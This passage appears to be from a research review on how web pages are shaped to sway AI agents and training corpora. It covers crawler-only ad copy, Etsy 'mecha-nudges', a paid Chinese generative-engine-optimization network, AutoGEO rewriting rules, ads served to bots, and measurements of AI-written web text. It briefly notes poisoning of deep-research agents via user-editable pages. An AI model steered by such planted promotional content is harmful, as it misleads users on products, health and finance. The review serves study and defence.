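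People outside a site can't easily tell when it serves machines a different version of a page. A researcher who found the bank's advert in a corpus and opened the original page to check would see an article without it. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search services also fetch pages as a browser would and flag any text that appears only in the machine version. Developers could do the same when they collect training data, though they would have to make a second request for each page they check.

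## Pages written to sway AI agents

A site owner can write for AI agents by rewording the ordinary page, without publishing a separate copy for machines. People and agents then read the same text, but the agents respond to the new wording. Training crawlers already collect ordinary web pages and corpus filters already handle them, so a reworded page can enter training data more easily than an llms.txt file.

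Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for this kind of rewording in over six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They build on the idea of a nudge, a small change in presentation that shifts people's choices without removing options or altering prices, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. A "mecha-nudge" shifts the choices of AI agents without making the page noticeably worse for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing. A shopper who has already read the reviews would ignore the phrase, but a shopping agent might not. A change with this effect counts as a mecha-nudge whatever the seller's motive, even if the seller merely copied it from a rival.

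### How wording can steer a careful reader

The study starts from Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. A sender and a receiver begin with the same belief μ₀(*z*) about some fact *z*. The sender commits in advance to a rule π(*s* | *z*), the probability of sending message *s* when the fact is *z*. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message and updates the belief:

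μ(*z* | *s*) = μ₀(*z*) π(*s* | *z*) / [sum of μ₀(*z*′) π(*s* | *z*′) over every possible fact *z*′].

The receiver then takes the action *a*\* that looks best under the new belief. The sender tries to find the rule with the highest average payoff *v*(*a*\*, *z*).

Suppose that 30% of the hotels on a booking site are quiet, and that an agent recommends a hotel only if the chance that it is quiet is at least 50%. Without descriptions, the agent recommends none. If the site calls all the quiet hotels and no others "peaceful", the agent recommends those 30%. If the site also uses the word for three in seven of the noisy hotels, 60% of all hotels are called "peaceful". Half of those are quiet, so the agent recommends all 60%. This doubles the recommendations, even though the agent takes into account how the site uses the word and reasons correctly.

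This theory is hard to apply to product descriptions, because nobody can list every possible text and a language model does not carry out exact Bayesian updates. Frey and Ethayarajh therefore measure usable information, which is how much a text helps a given kind of model predict something, so the amount depends on the reader. For example, encrypting an English sentence destroys none of its information in the usual mathematical sense, but a translation model can no longer use it.

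Let *X* be the text of a listing and *Y* an agent's decision about it. The measure compares the best predictions that a family of models can make with and without the text:

*H*(*Y*) = lowest average of −log₂(probability given to the actual decision), without the text

*H*(*Y* | *X*) = the same, with the text

usable information = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

If half of all decisions are "select" and half are "pass", a model without the listing's text can do no better than give each a 50% probability, for a loss of one bit per listing. If the text raises the probability the model gives the correct decision to 80%, the loss falls to 0.32 bits, so that listing supplies 0.68 bits. A misleading listing that lowers the probability from 50% to 20% supplies −1.32 bits.

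Frey and Ethayarajh prove that maximizing usable information solves a version of the persuasion problem in which the sender and receiver both want the intended decision to be predicted accurately. The booking site and the agent had different goals. A rise in usable information may therefore come from a seller finding words that sway agents, or from one stating a product's size and materials more clearly.

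### What changed on Etsy

The data contained 1.06 million listings from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 5.0 million from afterwards. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model instructed to be very selective, labeled a sample of about 500,000 listings from each period "select" or "pass" based on their titles and descriptions. The researchers then kept equal numbers of each label and trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for each period. One copy learned to predict the label from the listing's text, and the other from blank input. The gap in their performance on new listings measures the text's usable information about the label, in bits.

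The typical probability that the model gave to the correct label rose from about 78% before ChatGPT to 86% afterwards. This corresponds to a rise from 0.645 to 0.788 bits. The maximum is one bit, so the rise of 0.143 bits was about 40% of the possible increase. The rise was similar, at 0.117 and 0.122 bits, when models from Google and Alibaba did the labeling.

More usable information means that an agent's decision is easier to predict, not that the agent selects more listings. The sample sizes suggest that agents selected a smaller share of the newer listings. Keeping equal numbers of each label left about 154,000 older listings and 45,000 newer ones, so before balancing, the rarer label applied to roughly 15% of older listings and 4.5% of newer ones. Given the instructions, that label was presumably "select". Much of the rise in usable information could come from listings that have become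 easier to reject.

The timing partly fits a response to AI. These are the changes relative to July to September 2022:

| Listings created | Change in usable information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Each half-year from 2019 to mid-2022 | Between −0.047 and +0.007 |
| January–June 2023 | +0.110 |
| July–December 2023 | +0.076 |
| January–June 2024 | +0.054 |
| July–December 2024 | +0.088 |
| January–June 2025 | +0.120 |

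Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers adapted when ChatGPT appeared, lost interest because it could not read live listings, and started adapting again when ChatGPT Search arrived in October 2024. The jump in early 2023 stands out, but the dip and recovery are less certain because they are only about as large as the differences between half-years before ChatGPT existed.

Two comparison tests checked other explanations for the rise. If AI-assisted writing had caused it, having a model rewrite the old listings should reproduce it. When GPT-5-mini rewrote them to attract more clicks and sales while keeping the facts, usable information rose by only 0.019 bits. A commercial AI detector also classified fewer than 4% of the newer listings as mostly AI-written. The second test applied the same method to US drug labels, whose wording regulators control. Usable information changed by 0.003 bits,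 so the method does not find a rise in every kind of text written after 2022.

Neither test can rule out a change specific to Etsy. The rewriting kept the facts fixed, but real sellers may have added some. The median listing grew from 123 to 245 words, although controlling for length barely changed the result. The mix of products may also have changed. If more sellers began to offer ordinary mass-produced goods, a model looking for exceptional items would easily reject them. The researchers controlled for price, ratings and number of reviews, and a rise of 0.117 bits remained, but it is hard to tell from those three measures what a product is.

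The rise also varied by category. With Google's Gemma as the labeling model, it was 0.290 bits for clothing and 0.248 for electronics, but close to zero for books and art. The researchers suggest that sellers may hold back where buyers dislike AI. Deleting "junk" or "scarce" made the agent's decision harder to predict, while deleting "cheery" or "radiance" made it easier. These word results come from fewer than a hundred listings per word, but they give some reason to doubt that writing for agents just means adding praise.

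To test whether people also benefited, the researchers showed 20 listings each to paid volunteers. Participants said whether they liked each product, then estimated how well a stranger who had read the listing could guess their answer. Among the 525 participants whose responses were consistent enough to use, newer listings carried 0.015 bits less information than older ones, with a 95% range from −0.044 to 0.014. People seem to have gained little or nothing. The comparison with machines is loose, though, because the mach
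figure comes from actual predictions, while the human figure comes from people's guesses about their own predictability.

The link with sales is weak. Frey and Ethayarajh had no sales data, so they counted product reviews. Among newer listings that the agent would select, one extra bit was associated with 82% more reviews. The figure fell to 15.5% when they compared listings from the same seller and adjusted for age, and to 2.4% when they included listings the agent would pass over. The average listing gained only about a seventh of a bit, so even 15.5% per bit means roughly 2% more reviews.

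Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that their design cannot show what sellers intended or what caused the change. They observed listings, not the people writing them, and had no comparison group of similar sellers unaffected by ChatGPT. Sellers cannot have tuned their text to GPT-5-mini in particular, because OpenAI released it after the last of these listings went up, but some may still have written with AI in mind. *The Quiet Rewrite*, a summary from the researchers' own business school, Chicago Booth, describes seller forums full of debate about how to optimize for automation.

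### A paid network in China

The motive is clearer when a company hires a GEO vendor. The vendor writes promotional articles and publishes them through accounts it controls on platforms that chatbots search. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped a network of such accounts across the Chinese platforms Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai.

The researchers began by paying a vendor to promote a fictitious company. They then read the other articles by the accounts that published the promotion, collected the names of clients, searched the platforms for those names, and repeated the process with the accounts they found. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared copied titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. The analysis covers 1,985 accounts and 466,357 articles classified as paid placements.

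Only the two articles that the researchers bought are known to be paid placements. They inferred the rest from titles, a text classifier and each account's history, and only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. One person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels. In another check, the rule for accounts correctly identified 60 of 65 network accounts, but it also classed five of the seven ordinary accounts as network accounts. But the search probably missed about a third of the reachable accounts on Bilibili. The totals therefore give a fair indication of scale but not an exact count.

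These accounts have few followers (the median on Bilibili is nine), so their articles depend on search engines and chatbots to reach readers. Most of the articles promote ordinary products, but 17% of placements for lesser-known clients concern health and 14% concern finance, where bad advice can do harm.

Articles that answer a shopper's question with a ranked list or similar recommendation grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025 on Bilibili accounts outside the car industry. New accounts produced most of the growth. Among accounts active in both years, the median share rose only from 7% to 10%.

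The style then changed again. In March 2026 a national television programme showed a GEO service using ranked lists as evidence to get chatbots to recommend a fictitious product. Titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% by September 2026, while titles that posed a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Tang and colleagues cannot tell whether the vendors were avoiding attention or their clients wanted something different. A corpus filter trained to recognize the earlier promotional style could miss the newer pages.

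The researchers also put nine shopping questions that the network's articles targeted to nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin. The assistants cited 1,580 pages that could still be opened. The researchers counted how many came from the network under three definitions, each broader than the last.

| Level of attribution | What counts | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
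| Strict | A network account wrote the page | 4.5% |
| Extended | Also pages whose title matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account | 7.2% |
| Broad | Also any page that names the client | 20% |

For a hotel client, the strict level would count an article on the network's own account, the extended level would add a copy on a news portal, and the broad level would add a newspaper's independent review. The strict level misses many copies, while the broad level includes genuine coverage. At every level, the share applies only to subjects the network chose to promote. At the broad level, it ranged across assistants from 5% for DeepSeek to 38% for Wenxin. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which Baidu owns.

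Tang and colleagues compared 14 other clients that had long campaigns with the leading brands in their categories. Of 334 answers from eight assistants, 52% mentioned the client and 68% mentioned the leading brand. With only 14 questions, the gap was not statistically significant once the analysis treated answers to the same question as related.

Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without the campaigns. Clients appeared in at least 79% of answers in five categories and at most 17% in four, and clients with more placements did not appear more often. In the nine-question test, 59% of answers that cited a page naming the client also named the client, compared with 15% of other answers. The pages may have caused this difference, or well-known clients may attract both mentions in answers and coverage on web pages.

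Since June 2024, 188 accounts have published 1,185 articles that name one bicycle brand. Many of the articles rank it as the "king" in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". The chatbots Wenxin and Gemini both repeated the hierarchy, Wenxin in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the first brand's title to commercial promotion.

### Laboratory work on GEO

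Researchers have also tested how rewriting a page affects its place in AI answers. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term GEO and a set of test questions called GEO-Bench. *AgenticGEO* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this early work found that light edits, such as adding citations, statistics or quotable statements, could substantially increase a page's presence in an answer.

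Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, reran those edits with newer models and compared them with their own system, AutoGEO. For each question, a model receives five web pages and writes an answer that cites them. A page's visibility depends on how much of the answer cites it and how early those sentences come. With five pages, the average is about 20%. These are the results on GEO-Bench when Google's Gemini wrote the answers:

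| How the page was rewritten | Average visibility |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 19.4% |
| Repeated keywords | 18.1% |
| Added statistics | 19.9% |
| Added quotations | 23.1% |
| More fluent prose | 23.7% |
| AutoGEO | 34.9% |

Repeating keywords, an old trick for search engines, slightly reduced visibility. AutoGEO did better because it learns a model's preferences from the model's own answers. For each question, it takes the two pages whose visibility differs most and asks a language model to explain the difference. It extracts the main points from each explanation, merges those from thousands of questions into a short list of rules, and discards the unclear ones. A language model rewrites other pages to follow the list. One rule for general questions is to explain causes and mechanisms. The rules for shopping questions include giving step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations.

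Wu and colleagues also trained a small model to rewrite pages, rewarding it for raising visibility, following the rules and preserving the original meaning. It raised visibility to 27.1% on the same test at less than 1% of the full system's cost. The rules learned from Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by 79% to 84%, so site owners would not need a different version of a page for every chatbot. Shared rules could make pages more alike, although the rules for shopping and for general questions had only 35% to 40% in common.

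Visibility is a share of one answer, so the gain depends on competitors not rewriting their pages too. If the owners of all five pages used AutoGEO, the average would return to 20%, and a training crawler would collect five rewritten pages in a style that no longer gave any of them an advantage.

AutoGEO mostly preserved the quality of the answers, unlike attacks that insert instructions for the model into a page. One exception was a test with Claude, in which a measure of how faithfully the answer used its sources fell from 96.5% to 85.0%.

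The laboratory gains probably overstate what owners can achieve on the open web. Every test gave the model its five pages, but a real page must first turn up in a search. Yuan and colleagues also report that the fixed editing strategies failed on nearly half of the test cases, and that learned rules tend to fit one engine too closely and work less well when it changes. To keep up, an owner may have to rewrite a page repeatedly, and successive Common Crawl snapshots could capture several versions of it.

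More elaborate AI systems, such as agents that write long research reports, are also vulnerable to manipulation. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that these agents often rely on the same few pages that anyone can edit.

### Advertising addressed to agents

Some companies now pay openly to reach AI agents. Time began selling ads aimed at agents on 28 July 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). The ads appear in the Markdown copies of pages that Time sends to approved bots. The first buyers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, a professional association. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* describes each ad as a set of questions and answers about the brand, labelled "sponsored content".

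The sales pitch is that an agent passes what it reads on to many people. "When you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT," Jonah Goodhart, head of the ad company Mobian, told Digiday. That would be true of an ad in the model's training data, but not of one the model retrieves for a single answer.

Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, requested Time's articles under the names of different crawlers to see which ones receive the ads. Requests as the training crawlers GPTBot and ClaudeBot got the Markdown copies, as did requests as the bots that fetch pages for live answers. About a quarter of the copies had an ad before the article, and the ad made up 41% to 70% of those files. Requests as Google's crawler got the ordinary page, while requests as Common Crawl's and Meta's got an error.

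This was one commentator's test with imitated crawlers, and Lane's first result was wrong because Time's security system reacted to the software that sent the requests. The corrected result is still plausible because Chen and colleagues independently found a bank's sponsored text in pages that a major news publisher sent to AI crawlers.

If Lane is right, the ads could reach the private corpora of OpenAI and Anthropic but not the public ones built from Common Crawl, where outside researchers might notice them. Whether the ads stay in the training data depends on filtering. The Ally ad includes a block of code with curly brackets, and FineWeb's rules discard any page that contains a curly bracket. A developer using those rules would lose the whole page, including the journalism, unless an earlier step removed the code. Duplicate removal would do little about the repeated ad. If two pages were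 each half the same ad and half a different article, they would share a third of their five-word runs, and FineWeb's program would match them only about 0.2% of the time.

The ad's text may become separated from its disclosure label. Lane notes that search systems often split long pages into pieces, so a piece from the middle of the ad would carry Time's name but no disclosure. The same could happen in training if a developer cuts long documents into shorter sequences.

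Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, says AI services visit some articles more often than Time sees those articles cited, and concludes that "clearly they're storing the information". A search index or an incomplete count of citations would explain the gap equally well, and Howard has a commercial interest in the claim because he is selling ads. The Media Copilot reports that Perplexity, which licenses Time's articles, called the ads deceptive.

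### From a live answer to a corpus

All of this evidence concerns the choices and answers a model produces with the page in its context. Nobody in these studies trained a later model on the text and checked what it had learned. Promotional wording can influence a later model only if a training crawler collects it, the developer's filters keep it, and enough of it remains to have an effect.

Collection is the easiest condition to meet. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that few shopping sites block GPTBot. The Chinese network often republishes an article on another platform within an hour, so a crawler that cannot reach one site may find the same text elsewhere. Baidu could train on articles from Baijiahao, its own platform, without crawling them.

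Some of these pages would pass the filters more easily than others. An article that ranks ten brands of liver tablet in full paragraphs has the punctuation and line lengths that FineWeb's filters require, while an Etsy listing that puts sizes and materials on separate lines may fail. FineWeb-Edu would probably drop most pages of both kinds, because it scores school-level subjects higher than business. AutoGEO's instruction to explain causes and mechanisms is close to what a classifier for educational value scores highly, so pages it rewrites for chatbots might also pass that filter, though no one has tested this.

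Removing duplicates is effective against crude campaigns. Vendors reuse templates, and 7.5% of the network's placements share an exact title with an article on another account. If the articles' texts are also nearly identical, FineWeb's program would keep only one copy from each group per snapshot. But the 1,185 articles about the bicycle brand have 716 different titles, and if their texts differ as much, most would remain. AI makes such variants easy to produce.

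Even then, at an assumed 1,000 tokens per article, all 466,357 placements would total about 0.5 billion tokens, or 0.003% of a corpus the size of FineWeb. They could hardly affect a model's general knowledge. They could matter much more for a little-known brand, because a thousand promotional articles may be most of what the corpus contains about it. Training experiments with planted text give a better idea of how many pages are needed to have an effect.

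Some of the techniques would also be of no use in training. Half of the network's ranked-list titles in 2026 include the year, and half repeat the words of the likely question, which helps a search system find the page. Pretraining involves no search or user question, so those features give the page no special weight. A claim repeated across many pages, such as that the bicycle brand is king, is more likely to carry over into the model.

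## Measurements of sameness in web text

Many site owners now have a chatbot write for them. If most use the same few models, unrelated sites could end up with similar text. The effect on later models depends on how much web text AI writes, how similar that text is, and how much of it ends up in training data.

### How much text AI writes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement, covering 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

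Every page went through Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. English pages also went through Binoculars, which checks how predictable a text is to language models. Open Pangram makes many mistakes. Among pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. In benchmark tests, it caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English texts but only 36% of those in other languages.

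Known error rates can be corrected for. If a detector flags a share *f* of pages, wrongly flags a share *a* of human pages and catches a share *s* of AI pages, then

true AI share = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

If Open Pangram flags 27% of English pages, the true share is about 33%, given the error rates above. Visokay and colleagues refine this correction by using separate error rates for different kinds of page.

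In August 2026, Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reported that roughly 10% of English pages were written with AI by July 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and detector but put the share of English-only pages at 33% a month later. Pew sampled 490,000 pages, 10,000 from each of 49 crawls, and used a cut-off that flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT.

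Differences in method explain some of this gap. Pew did not correct for AI text that the detector missed. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which make up 42% of the archive. Even if all of those pages were human-written, counting them would lower the 33% estimate only to about 19%. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's more accurate commercial model and got similar totals. For English pages in the archive, the evidence supports a range from a tenth to a third, and nobody has explained the rest of the difference.

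Studies of new pages find higher shares of AI-generated text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, and ran the longest paragraph of each through Pangram's commercial detector. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covered only articles and lists, 55,400 in total, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) classified whole sites, using Binoculars scores from at least 15 pages of each.

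| Study | Sample | Human text wrongly flagged | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 4.5%, then corrected | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | About 1% | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages in that sample dated after ChatGPT's release | About 1% | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived in early to mid-2025 | None in tests on passages over 50 words | 35% |
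| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 1.4% to 1.8% | 50% |
| He and colleagues | Sites first crawled in 2024 or 2025 | 1.2% of sites | 10% |

Much of the difference between these estimates comes from what each study counts. Pew's 10% covers the whole crawl, including pages written long before ChatGPT, while its 35% covers only pages published since ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so the 35% describes an unusual subset. Graphite's sample consists of articles, which companies mass-produce to attract search traffic. Graphite also counts only articles that are mostly AI-written, whereas Visokay and colleagues include pages that AI has edited.

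The choice of detector seems to matter less than the choice of pages. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) described an earlier Graphite study of 65,000 pages that relied on a single detector, Surfer. That study's estimates were only 3.3 points higher on average.

On Etsy, the outlier, the detector that Frey and Ethayarajh used classified fewer than 4% of listings since ChatGPT's release as mostly AI-written. The rate was nearly the same for listings that made an agent's decision more predictable and those that made it less predictable. A listing in which AI had polished two sentences out of ten would not count towards the 4%. Even so, the result illustrates that people can write for AI agents without having AI do the writing.

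### Pages that few people visit

Most of the growth in the AI share has been on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. In August 2026 the AI share was 11.6% in the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, and 27.5% in the bottom tier. The two lowest tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for 79% of the increase since late 2021. The AI share was about 6% for both government and university pages, compared with 29.5% for .com pages.

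A person browsing the web therefore sees less AI text than the page counts suggest. A training corpus is less protected from AI text, because a builder who takes pages from Common Crawl without weighting them by readership gives the rabbit breeder's page the same weight as a Wikimedia page.

Sources disagree on whether search engines filter out mostly AI-written pages. Graphite says that such articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. But when He and colleagues searched Bing for 2,000 WikiHow article titles, they classified 10% of the sites in the results as mostly AI-written and found no sign that these ranked lower. The share was 4.3% in a random sample of Common Crawl sites, but 10% among the newest sites in that sample, so Bing may return more new sites rather than favour AI text.

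### Sameness in wording

A large share of AI text would make the web more uniform only if that text were less varied than what people write. Pages can resemble each other in wording, content or format, and one kind of similarity can change without the others.

Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* (2026) reports Pew's comparison of recent web pages with a snapshot from 2023. Em dashes appear twice as often and Oxford commas 63% more often. Words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "testament", have more than doubled, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" have nearly tripled. A word can double in frequency and still be rare, though, so these increases are weak evidence about the overall variety of web text.

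Dolezal and colleagues tested overall variety and found no clear decline. They broke the opening of each page into overlapping runs of three characters, measured how many runs pairs of pages shared, and compared the monthly average with that month's AI share. The correlation was 0.24 over 33 months, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 17% of the time. Repetitive text is easier to compress, but the pages did not become easier to compress. 83% of US adults surveyed for the same study agreed that distinct writing styles were disappearing.

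The test could easily miss a convergence in sentence structure or tone, because runs of three characters mostly reflect ordinary English spelling, which a novelist and a chatbot share.

### Sameness in content and opinion

To compare the meaning of texts, researchers use a model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. They then score pairs of texts by cosine similarity, which ranges from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

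By this measure, Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another than other pages were, with an average similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053. Pages were also more similar in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). The effect on the web as a whole is much smaller than 33%. If AI pages resemble human pages only as much as human pages resemble one another, a web that is 35% AI-written has an average similarity 4% higher than one written entirely by people.

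It is also unclear what has converged. If owners use AI mainly for marketing articles, AI pages will be alike because they cover the same few subjects, even if each says something different. The study's closest measure of opinion was tone. AI pages scored 0.70 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.34 for the rest. That fits a web with more promotion, but pages can share a cheerful tone without agreeing about, say, bridge safety. The share of false claims did not rise with the share of AI pages.

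*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) avoided the problem of differing subjects by giving many models the same requests. It collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto word for word.

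Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but that is a low baseline for these scores because any two sensible answers to one request share a subject and a form. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looks for a fairer comparison in the original data, using pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models.

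A smaller effect remains, since about 61% of the original pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas. In a set of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river. People have used this metaphor since Heraclitus, and neither study has a human comparison group to show whether they use it less often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but dropped them because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

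They also found that the variety of the answers depends on the request. When they asked 15 newer models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, one measure of variety more than tripled, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. A hotel owner who asks a chatbot for "a description of my hotel" will probably get one more like other hotels' descriptions than an owner who gives it unusual details.

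Controlled writing studies provide the missing comparison with human writing, at least for stories and essays. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some writers could get ideas for a short story from a language model and others could not. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative, but those stories were more similar to one another than the unassisted ones. The experiment used volunteers with a set task, so it does not show how large the loss of variety is on the web.

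AI can also increase variety. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) had models rewrite news articles and compared the embeddings of articles on the same topic. The rewrites increased variety where existing coverage was uniform and reduced it where coverage was already varied. DeepSeek-V3.2 also dropped named people, places and organizations at more than twice the rate of human journalists adapting the same sources. Ten AI rewrites of the bridge article could therefore have varied embeddings and still all leave out the engineer's name.

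### Sameness in format

The evidence on format is the weakest, partly because researchers remove it before they measure anything. Dolezal and colleagues tested only one paragraph per page for AI writing, and most of these studies use the same extraction program, which strips out menus and layout. The number of links per thousand words, one of the few format features measured, did not change significantly as the AI share rose. Visokay and colleagues report that the share of pages in their archive with 300 words or more rose from 49% to 54% between 2019 and 2026, but AI may not have caused the increase.

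The growth of ranked-list articles in the Chinese promotion network is a clearer case of a shared format, though it concerns paid placements on a few platforms. Website builders also made pages uniform well before chatbots did. Open Pangram's false alarms on old pages written by humans tend to cluster within sites, and Visokay and colleagues think templates trigger them.

Chatbots differ in the formats they favour. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor, 132 of the 750 answers offered several to choose from, and five of the models produced most of those.

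### Whether AI readers prefer AI-written text

If the systems that choose pages prefer text by other AI systems, their choices could amplify a modest sameness. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested for this preference in *AI–AI bias* (*PNAS*, 2025), using 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then acted as buyers or reviewers and chose between a human and an AI description of the same item, seeing each pair in both orders.

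Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recomputed the results from the stored counts of 21,828 valid choices and matched every published figure. On average, the models picked the AI-written description for 78% of products, 61% of papers and 63% of films. When GPT-4 wrote the product descriptions, the five models picked them 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

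The preference for AI-written abstracts is harder to call a bias. In a 2024 preprint by Laurito and colleagues, research assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 60% of the time, so those abstracts may have been better. In a typical run, the order of the two texts alone decided the models' choice on about 40% of items. Because the models were given each pair in both orders, this effect pulls the averages towards 50% and probably hides some of the preference.

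Żatuchin found no sign that models favour their own writing over that of other models. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, but its range included zero, and the test would very probably have detected an advantage of five points. An older question-answering experiment by Tan and colleagues found an advantage of about 15 points, but in that experiment a model's own text also repeated answers the model already tended to give.

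A preference that all models share affects the web more than each model's preference for its own output, because a shared preference keeps the choices of rival chatbots from offsetting one another. Suppose 24% of the pages on a subject are AI-written, and a chatbot repeatedly picks one of two random pages. If it picks the AI-written page 78% of the time when only one of the two is AI-written, then AI-written pages would make up 34% of its picks.

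Żatuchin's recount confirms the arithmetic but does not repeat the experiment, whose models date from 2024 or earlier. The 78% may not hold for current models, or for pages that differ in substance as well as style.

Before a chatbot can choose a page, a search system has to find it. Many search systems use a dense retriever, which turns the question and every page into embeddings and ranks pages by how close their embeddings are to the question's. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared human and AI versions of two datasets and found no consistent bias towards either in retrievers that had not been trained on examples of relevant results. Training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions and passages, shifted the rankings towards AI text, and training on AI-written text produced a strong bias towards it. These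 findings do not support the claim in early studies that dense retrievers generally rank AI-written passages above human ones with the same meaning.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examined the same question with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets and, as its title indicates, reached the same conclusion. Developers could therefore reduce the preference by changing the training data. It could also grow if they train new retrievers on a web that contains more AI text.

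### How much of this reaches a corpus

Developers filter web text, remove duplicates and include old text in training data, all of which should weaken the effect. Old text helps most, except on recent events, which it doesn't cover. If the AI share rose steadily between the dates that Visokay and colleagues report, it averaged about 11% of pages from February 2023 to August 2026. A corpus with equal numbers of pages from before and after February 2023 would then be only about 6% AI-written, which is far from the conditions that produce model collapse in experiments.

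Removing duplicates helps much less because it leaves reworded pages in place, and ordinary quality filters do not check who wrote a page. Developers could add an AI-text detector such as Open Pangram. Applied to 100 English pages, 33 of which contain AI text, it would remove about 24 of those 33 and three human pages, cutting the AI share to 12%. But it would also delete more than a quarter of human-written pages that mix English with another language, and miss most AI text in other languages. For developers who care about variety, using it on multilingual or non-English pages might do more harm than good.

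Nobody appears to have measured whether variety is falling in a finished training corpus. Visokay and colleagues measured the AI-generated share of Common Crawl's raw pages, not their variety. Dolezal and colleagues measured variety in archived pages, before the filtering a developer would apply. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb, which is a finished corpus, but tracked its sources and educational scores, not its variety.

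FineWeb is public, so researchers could use it to measure whether web text is becoming more uniform. They would need to compare similar texts, because a corpus can look more uniform when only its mix of subjects or sites has changed. For example, they could take equal numbers of news articles about bridge closures from the 2019 and 2026 parts of the corpus, matched for length and type of site. Snapshots from before 2022 would show how much variety fluctuates without AI. Repeating the 2019 and 2026 comparison on the raw pages would show whether filtering reduces or increases any loss of variety.

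The choice of measure matters as much as the sample. Average similarity between embeddings would not detect the loss of the engineers' names that AI rewrites leave out. Counting distinct people, causes and opinions would reveal it, as would counting the facts that appear in only one article, which model collapse removes first. Format would have to be measured separately on the original pages, since FineWeb's extraction removes most of it. Even a good study of FineWeb could only suggest what has happened to the private corpora used to train the leading commercial models.

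## Training experiments on missing and rewritten pages

Counts of refusals show how the training data are changing, but not whether the resulting models are worse. Testing this requires training one model with the refused pages and another without them. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues did this at two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025).

Researchers have measured the data compliance gap, which is the difference in performance between two models trained identically except that one's training data leaves out pages whose owners have opted out. The gap varies with the subject tested, model size and length of training.

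### How the experiment worked

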